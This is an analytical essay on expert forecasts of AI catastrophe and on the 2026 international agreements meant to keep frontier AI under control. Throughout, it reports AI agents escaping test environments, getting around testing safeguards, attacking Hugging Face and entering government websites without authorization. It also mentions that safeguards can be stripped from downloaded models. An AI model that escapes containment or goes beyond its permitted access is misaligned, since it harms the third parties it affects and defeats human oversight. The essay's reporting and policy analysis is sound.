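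Selection bias is a more serious problem for some other groups. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which may explain some of the gap between their forecasts. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Most of them work on preventing such risks, and people who think the danger is negligible seldom choose that career.

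No one has a track record of predicting human extinction, so the nearest substitute is accuracy on shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters' record in other fields is therefore not a strong reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*.

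AI researchers have also underestimated how fast AI improves. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, as Live Science reported. This error is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner, but researchers who misjudged the speed could still be right that people would stay in control.

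These weaknesses make it unwise to treat 5%, or any other figure, as a measurement. AI Impacts makes the more modest claim that its survey refutes the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, which it does. The survey also counts against the claim that experts agree disaster is the likely result, because most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

### Where the respondents come from

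The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study came from 37 countries, according to IDM. Grace and colleagues compare their respondents by the region where they took their first degree, so someone who studied in Beijing and now works in California counts under Asia. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Researchers who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, so the survey might slightly understate how worried researchers are overall.

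Concern among AI researchers is therefore not limited to the West. But the survey invited only people who had published at one of the six venues, which leaves out most researchers in countries with little AI research. When Grace and colleagues compare expectations of good and bad outcomes, they separate only Asia, North America and everywhere else, so respondents who studied in Nigeria, Brazil and Germany are grouped together.

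## What governments and AI companies say and have signed

By the autumn of 2026, presidents, prime ministers and the heads of AI companies were warning about losing control of AI in much the same words as the more worried researchers. In seven weeks they also signed three joint documents about it: a call by 22 leaders, an accord between President Donald Trump and AI executives, and a declaration in Paris. The signatories promised much less than the warnings might suggest.

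### The United States

The American government could do more about frontier AI than any other, because most of the companies building it are American. Over the autumn, Trump changed how he talked about the dangers of AI. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

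Trump did not soften in the same way on international rules. At the UN General Assembly in September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), issued by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, summed up the American view as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition", in an interview for Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026). That is a critic's paraphrase, and Trump's November remark about guardrails is milder. A serious argument for the American position is that if the United States slowed down and China did not, the most capable systems would belong to a government that Washington trusts less, and nobody would be safer. This argument assumes that an international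 scheme could not hold both countries back, though that would be its purpose.

Instead of regulating, Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord sets out four voluntary steps. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. The text leaves open whether the steps will later become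 law.

Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord does not provide for a public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Suppose an auditor found that a company's agents regularly escaped from their test environments. The board could stop the tests, or it could continue them because it expected a rival to overtake the company otherwise. The accord leaves that choice with people who have a strong financial reason to continue. An honest audit would still be useful, because a board that had read it could not later claim ignorance.

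### China and the European Union

China's government wants countries to make international AI rules through the United Nations. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) supports the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states. It calls for risk assessment and testing, and for helping developing countries with AI. China has also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The clearest Chinese text on loss of control is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), non-binding guidance that includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

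The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework. This is weak support, and China gives up little by offering it while the United States refuses such oversight. Because of that refusal, China has not had to say whether it would let foreign inspectors examine its companies' training runs, which would be a harder test of its support.

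The US and Chinese governments moved further apart during the summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Within about six weeks, AI executives joined the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, in Évian, and the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The choice of forum matters to both governments because China does not belong to the G7 and the United States is only one of 193 members in a UN forum.

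The European Union has gone further than either in making law. Its AI Act requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. But the EU's main threat is to keep a model off the European market, which gives it little power over a model that a company in California uses only internally, like the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

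### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has no power to set the pace of AI development himself, has repeatedly asked governments to act together. In Geneva in July, he called for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" the future, a reference to having AI write software from loose instructions. In his farewell address to world leaders on September 22, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre.

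"Pacing" has become a popular word partly because it can mean different things. Ten days before the speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to keep advancing AI but to take the time they need to build safeguards. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed with him. But someone who wants a pause of several years could also call that pacing. We can't learn much from agreement among people who use the word until they say who would decide that a safeguard was ready, and what would happen if it was not.

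Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made more specific demands in an open letter on September 14. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation is "nowhere near sufficient". He asked the countries that host frontier companies to verify what the companies' AI systems can do, and to make the companies report serious incidents and examine their effects on human rights. He also wanted the United States and China to align their rules, so that neither would attract companies by being lax.

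Türk warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", using "existential" much more broadly than Bostrom does. A loss of privacy, for example, could affect every aspect of people's lives without threatening humanity's survival. Türk thinks people should judge AI primarily by its effects on human rights, including the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, so for him extinction and present harms are part of the same problem. This avoids the dispute over which distracts from the other, but gives little guidance on which to address first.

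He wrote in his letter that the few states that host the AI companies have a "particular obligation" to hold them accountable, because only those states can do it directly. He said all states should work out the wider rules together, because "no country can govern this technology alone". He added that people now entering adulthood will live with the consequences of these decisions without having had a say in them.

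### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments that do not lead in AI produced the most ambitious of the three documents. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre explained his reasons by arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. He had begun contacting other leaders after public warnings from AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. When he texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in."

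Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the resulting text on September 21. The full version, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
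- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

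The first request is addressed to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. Each signatory could pass a domestic law requiring tests, but few have a frontier developer it would apply to. Testing before deployment would also come too late to prevent some kinds of loss of control. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a rule that covered only the release of models would not have prevented it.

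The third request contains the boldest idea, an institution able to verify what companies and states are doing, which would be new in AI. It is also the most cautiously worded, since the signatories only want UN members to "explore" creating the institution. They do not define the thresholds. Even if everyone agreed on one, such as an AI system that can carry out AI research without human help, the proposed response to crossing it is a meeting. The text does not specify what the meeting could decide or whether a state would have to obey.

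The Call does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Unlike the Call, the one-sentence statement that researchers and executives signed in 2023 mentions extinction and proposes no measures. The Call's milder wording probably helped it gain support, because a leader who thinks talk of extinction is overblown can still want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control".

The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who did not represent a country. Some reports give 21 or 22 countries. Zeff and colleagues describe the movement behind the Call as a club of Western leaders, which fits 13 of the 20 countries, most of them European. The other seven are Bahrain,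 Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No one from Latin America was among the first signatories, but other leaders can still sign.

According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. The two frontier states, the United States and China, had therefore not accepted even the request to explore an institution. But countries that did not sign did not necessarily disagree. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. France had pressed the Security Council to take up AI, and seven weeks later it hosted the meeting that produced the Paris declaration.

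### The Security Council briefing

Three company leaders and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, addressed the Security Council on September 23. Amodei told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and said no Council member could contain them alone. Two days earlier, experts speaking for the Scientific Panel had warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

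Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that democratic processes and accountable governments must shape them. He noted that rival countries have sometimes cooperated over a powerful new technology, and said they should do so now.

Altman's argument supports a role for governments, but it doesn't settle which ones. The US government answers to American voters, so moving decisions to it from AI companies would give Kenyans and Brazilians no more say than before. Altman's call for international cooperation suggests that he sees this problem, but cooperation could mean anything from exchanging test results to giving other countries a vote.

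The third executive was Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Aguirre reports that Delangue, Altman and Amodei called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, none of which requires a company to stop developing anything.

The member states were more divided than the speakers, and the briefing produced no commitments. France had asked the Council to discuss AI and security, and at the General Assembly the day before, President Emmanuel Macron and Stubb had pressed for stronger controls. According to Reuters, the United States and China disagreed over whether AI needs global guardrails or whether governments should largely leave it to the market. Their disagreement matters especially in the Security Council. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but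 any of its five permanent members, including both frontier states, can veto them.

### The Paris declaration

Unlike the Call, the Paris declaration of November 9 was signed by companies as well as governments, and it includes some promises. Macron hosted the meeting, which about 50 people attended. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks it is meant to reduce.

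The firmest promise is the developers' commitment to install ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Unlike testing before deployment, this covers the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack. On paper, it also addresses the worry that AI systems might resist being switched off. But developers can only shut a model down in time if somebody notices what the agents are doing, and in July the agents had been posting messages to one another for days. Developers also cannot shut down copies of a model running on computers they do not control.

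Other promises are looser. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices. A company could therefore decline an evaluator and still claim to have kept its word. All signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This promise requires nothing yet in countries whose authorities have set no such standards.

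Governments and companies also agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, with a shared public repository. This could help countries without their own testing laboratory. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They were more cautious about reporting serious incidents, recognising "the value of strengthening" existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration also recognises a need for law that makes clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, though it does not yet create a right to compensation. This may be the most valuable passage for a country that builds no frontier AI, because its citizens could be harmed by a system that its own courts cannot reach.

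In the Prime Minister of Canada's version of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 9, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch government's version, dated November 10, adds "verification" to that list. Neither version sets up a body for verification.

The list of signatories changed too. The Canadian version lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Dutch one adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So three of the large countries missing from the Call signed in Paris. But most of the Call's signatories, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, are on neither Paris list. The Canadian version has ten companies and the Dutch one has nine, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero,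 was one of four civil society groups on the earlier list.

The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. It also contains no shared limits on risk, so two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models and draw opposite conclusions without either breaking the agreement.

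| Document | Governments | Companies | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September 21 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | None; it makes requests of them | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a future international institution |
| White House accord, September 29 | United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | An external auditor, with reports going to each company's board |
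| Paris declaration, November 9 | Nine countries on the Dutch list | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and five others on the Dutch list | National authorities, and independent evaluators in some cases |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in both of the last two rows. China is in neither, and no Chinese company has signed anything in the table. In September, Aguirre had asked for measures that went far beyond anything in the Paris declaration, including licences for AI systems before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself.

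### Company leaders' words and their companies' conduct

In July 2026 the heads of three leading American laboratories, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the federal government's role. An American-led body could act quickly because most of the companies would be under its jurisdiction, but other countries would have to trust it to protect them.

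This is a change from the previous year, when more than 200 experts and public figures called for binding international "red lines" that AI must not cross. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they had not joined that call when eWeek published *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. According to the article, AI companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google readily make voluntary commitments but have pushed back when governments tried to regulate them.

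OpenAI's conduct is the easiest to compare with its words. Altman told the Security Council that laboratories should not make the biggest decisions alone. Yet in July OpenAI decided on its own to resume the paused tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In late September the company confirmed that in the middle of the year its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Görgen writes that OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion. Promises to disclose incidents therefore depend on a company's ability to detect them.

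The comparison is less damning than it looks, partly because OpenAI has been unusually open about some of these failures. A company that published nothing would seem better behaved. Anthropic has also announced that its models broke out of testing environments, according to Global Issues. It is also not hypocritical to ask for rules while competing hard without them. A company that slowed down alone might lose customers to a less careful rival, which is a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Amodei signed the accord at the White House but told reporters that how to address the "very real risks" was "still under discussion".

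Competition explains less about how companies handle the less demanding precautions. Letting outside evaluators see a model, or promptly telling a government that agents have entered its systems, burdens a company far less than pausing development. The Paris signatories have promised some version of both. Publishing comparable test results and reporting the next serious incident before a journalist does would be better evidence of their good faith than their statements to the Security Council.

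### What governments in the Global South put first

Governments in the Global South generally put access to AI ahead of protection from it. Of the five areas of focus in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), three are about getting more out of AI (harnessing its benefits, building capabilities and stimulating investment). The other two are minimising risks and fostering cooperation. A government whose hospitals lack doctors has reason to put access first, because it loses something every year it goes without useful technology, whereas superintelligence is still hypothetical.

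India's domestic policy is similar. Its *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) adopt "innovation over restraint" as one of their principles, though safety is another. Internationally, India and Brazil have both supported a central role for the United Nations. Brazil hosted the 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes India, China and South Africa. In their statement on AI from that summit, the leaders put the UN at the centre of global governance and asked for help in building developing countries' capacity. Neither India nor Brazil signed the Call at its launch or appears on the Paris lists. Their support for the UN suggests that they may object more to rules drafted by a smaller group than to international rules in general.

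Görgen describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines while Trump and the companies agree on self-regulation. This is a fair description of the White House accord, which no other government signed, but it is less true of the Call for Control, whose first signatories include Kenya's president, William Ruto, and South Africa's, Cyril Ramaphosa. The signatories ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. A government that puts development first could support those requests without thinking that extinction is likely, but it would gain much less from an agreement that only slowed frontier AI down.

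## The case for an agreement among a few countries

Almost all the companies that build frontier AI work in a few countries, so only a few governments would have to act to slow it down or make it safer. This is the main reason for starting international rules with a small group, and perhaps for staying with one. Adan argues for wider talks in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, but gives a fair account of why governments often prefer narrow ones. Small groups agree more easily, the leading developer countries could remove much of the global risk by themselves, and other countries may later adopt their rules. People who expect superintelligence soon can add that there may be no time for a larger agreement, and that some of the facts negotiators need are too sensitive to share with 193 governments.

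### Where the computing power is

Computing power is the easiest part of frontier development to measure from outside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public records to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI, which published the study, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the site can do the work of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would be about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

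Comparing two data centres does not show the gap between two countries, but the gap in chip production is also very wide. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The concentration will therefore probably last at least a few years.

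China's AI models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. If American companies stopped advancing for longer than that, Chinese companies could overtake them. A rule binding only the United States would therefore not work for long, but a rule binding both countries would cover nearly all frontier development.

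Governments would still have to make their companies comply. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of firms in a small number of jurisdictions control the computing power, build the models, and make many of the most important decisions themselves. This supports an agreement among a few countries in one way, because the governments of those jurisdictions have legal power over the firms. American export controls on chips show that such power can be effective. Its effectiveness also depends on who is in office. The Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule.

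### Speed and secrecy

An agreement is easier to negotiate among fewer countries. Two governments have one relationship to manage, twenty have 190, and the UN's 193 members have 18,528. Countries often negotiate in blocs, so the difficulty doesn't grow as fast as the number of relationships, but each additional country still has its own parliament to satisfy and may want something in return for signing.

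Speed could matter more for AI than for most dangers. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions have required crises. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If the first real AI crisis were an existential catastrophe, nobody could build an institution afterwards. Two leaders who took the danger seriously could act before such a catastrophe.

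Secrecy is also a practical problem. A useful report on an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face would explain which weaknesses the agents exploited, and a reader could exploit them again before engineers fixed them. Governments also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The American government provides for voluntary checks on frontier models before release, and Chesterman notes that the benchmarking process is classified.

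But secrecy favors a small group of allies, while the figures on computing power favor an agreement between two rivals, the United States and China. Washington could share test results with London much more easily than with Beijing, which is probably the government it most wants to keep them from. Adan's point about consensus also supports only a group of similar countries, because it concerns groups that are alike as well as small. An agreement among allies would leave out China. One between the United States and China would cover the frontier, but they would have to negotiate with little of the trust that allies share.

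### What the United States and China have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. They have set no limits on what their companies may build.

Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September gave the talks some structure. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

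*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue". The American name doesn't show that the two sides are discussing machines that surpass people, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. In November Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence, but they did not discuss a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

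The incident channel could be valuable even without any other agreement. Suppose agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries also plan to share methods for testing models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that two days before the leaders met again, in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

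The main result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary gives two versions of the agreement: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second is much weaker, because a strike on a single vehicle might not count as major. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement also would not cover an agent that escaped from a company's test, as OpenAI's did in July.

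This is a modest result for a group of two, given that Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Having fewer governments involved makes an agreement easier to reach only if those governments want one. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Wide agreements and deep ones

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States may comply perfectly with a shallow agreement because it requires little change. They explained that a larger group may settle for a shallower agreement because, if every member has to consent, the terms can be no deeper than the least willing member will accept.

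Suppose five states are negotiating how long outsiders must test a frontier model before its developer may use it. State A would accept up to 12 months, B 9, C 6, D 3 and E only 1. Every state that joins must follow the same rule, and any state can refuse to join. The last two columns give the share of the world's frontier computing that each agreement would cover, first if the most willing states host most of it and then if the least willing do.

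| Members | Longest test all would accept | Share covered if A and B host 90% | Share covered if D and E host 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 months | 90% | 5% |
| A, B and C | 6 months | 95% | 10% |
| A, B, C and D | 3 months | 98% | 50% |
| All five | 1 month | 100% | 100% |

If A and B host most of the frontier computing, they should go ahead without the others. Admitting everyone would cover the last 10% but cut the test from nine months to one. If D and E host most of it, even an excellent rule between A and B would cover almost none of it. To cover more than half, A and B need E, which will accept only a one-month test.

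In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that the order in which states join can reduce this trade-off. The keenest states write the rules, and others join once they are willing to accept them. Such an agreement can end up deeper than one that included every state from the start. In the example, C would join A and B once its government accepted a nine-month test, instead of bargaining the test down to six months.

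This is a good argument for starting with the most willing states, but the case for a US–China agreement is based on the two countries' computing power, and the most powerful states may be the least willing. Chesterman observes that in talks on autonomous weapons, the better able states were to deploy such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the last column of the table is closer to reality.

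The example also suggests that including countries without frontier companies need not weaken a safety rule. A nine-month test places no direct burden on a country with no developer to test, so its government might accept a twelve-month one. It may want something else in exchange, such as cheaper access to AI, and bargaining over that may delay the agreement. Negotiators can also avoid the result in the table by giving members different duties or by offering the least willing state something it wants.

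### Whether rules made by a few spread

A small group of countries can defend leaving others out for now if its rules will reach them later. Adan cites the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as a precedent. It applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe, even if their own governments had no part in drafting it. Governments elsewhere have also drawn on it for their own laws.

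The global minimum tax gives countries less reason to stay outside. Governments first discussed it in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in the G20. More than 130 countries later joined. The tax sets a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. If one country taxes a company at 5%, another can collect the missing 10%. A tax haven that stays outside therefore gains much less from its low rate.

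Two other agreements failed. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s, would have protected companies that invest abroad. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which several mostly rich countries signed in 2011, covered counterfeit goods and online copyright infringement. Adan thinks both seem to have faltered because the countries they excluded distrusted them. Opposition within the participating countries was also a major cause. France, an OECD member, pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests across Europe. An agreement among a few countries can therefore also lose the support of its own members and their public.

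The successes suggest that rules spread when outsiders lose something by ignoring them. A club that controlled the best chips could sell them only to countries whose developers followed its safety rules. But this would put no pressure on the country that controls the chips. The minimum tax is a warning, because in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of it. A tax agreement can survive that exemption, but an AI agreement with the same one would not cover most frontier AI development.

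Rules can also start with many countries and become stronger over time. Chesterman gives the example of human rights, where governments deliberately began with broad participation and weaker obligations, and the norms then developed over the twentieth century. AI rules could develop the same way if superintelligence is several decades away, but they would probably come too late if it is a few years away.

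### When the members are rivals

Two rivals negotiating alone might agree on nothing important. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

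The gap in computing power between the United States and China makes a fair rule hard to design. A limit on the size of training runs would bind American companies first, because they have the biggest data centres. A freeze on new data centres would hold China to its present small share. Each government would have reason to prefer the rule the other finds unacceptable. Either rule would also need inspections, which neither government has offered. Satellite images can show how big a data centre is, but not what its owners are training there.

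Supporters of bilateral talks can answer that even hostile rivals can fear the same thing. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten China as much as the United States, and analysts quoted after the September summit regarded AI as a shared risk, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The American lead could also help, because a country nine months ahead can spend some of that time on safety without being overtaken. But it has to be willing to let the lead shrink, and Bessent's remarks suggest that the United States is not.

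The opposite danger is that the United States and China agree to forbid everyone else to train frontier systems while continuing to train their own. This might lower the risk of losing control, because fewer developers would be taking chances, but it would also leave two governments with enormous power and no outsider able to check how they used it. Other countries could judge such an agreement partly by whether it limited its members' most powerful systems. The United States and China have not announced any such limits so far.

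## The practical case for including countries that do not build frontier AI

A government that cared about preventing a catastrophe but not about fairness might still want Kenya or Brazil to help make the rules. Adan argues that rules made by developed countries alone will probably fail unless many more states eventually join. Her practical reasons are that AI capabilities spread, that countries included early are more likely to comply later, that excluded countries may join rival groups, and that outsiders have useful knowledge. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) adds that some of these countries have leverage over how companies build AI. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

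### How fast AI capabilities spread

Adan expects many more countries to gain abilities that only a few have today, as AI development gets cheaper and technical knowledge spreads. Prices have fallen, as she predicted. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a September 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of only five- to tenfold a year, which would still cut the cost to between $10,000 and $40,000 in two years.

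A low price does not give a country control of a model, because the company running it can still turn customers away. But developers of downloadable models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and alter them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for a newer model tested in October, so the gap may not be closing steadily.

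Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. AISI points out that users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

Altering a model is also far cheaper than building one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Abungu and colleagues describe a method that cut the memory needed to fine-tune one large model from over 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single AI chip. They worry that somebody could download a powerful model and make it less safe without making it less powerful, and they think developers in India and Singapore already have the skill to do this.

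Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that only 3.6% of the companies using the American payments platform Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. But that figure is a poor measure of misuse, since an attacker needs only one copy. Defenders also need only one copy, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

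Sceptics can reply that only older capabilities spread, while the newest stay with the best-funded developers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that the gap it measured does not predict whether downloadable models will match the unusually large jumps two closed models made in April 2026.

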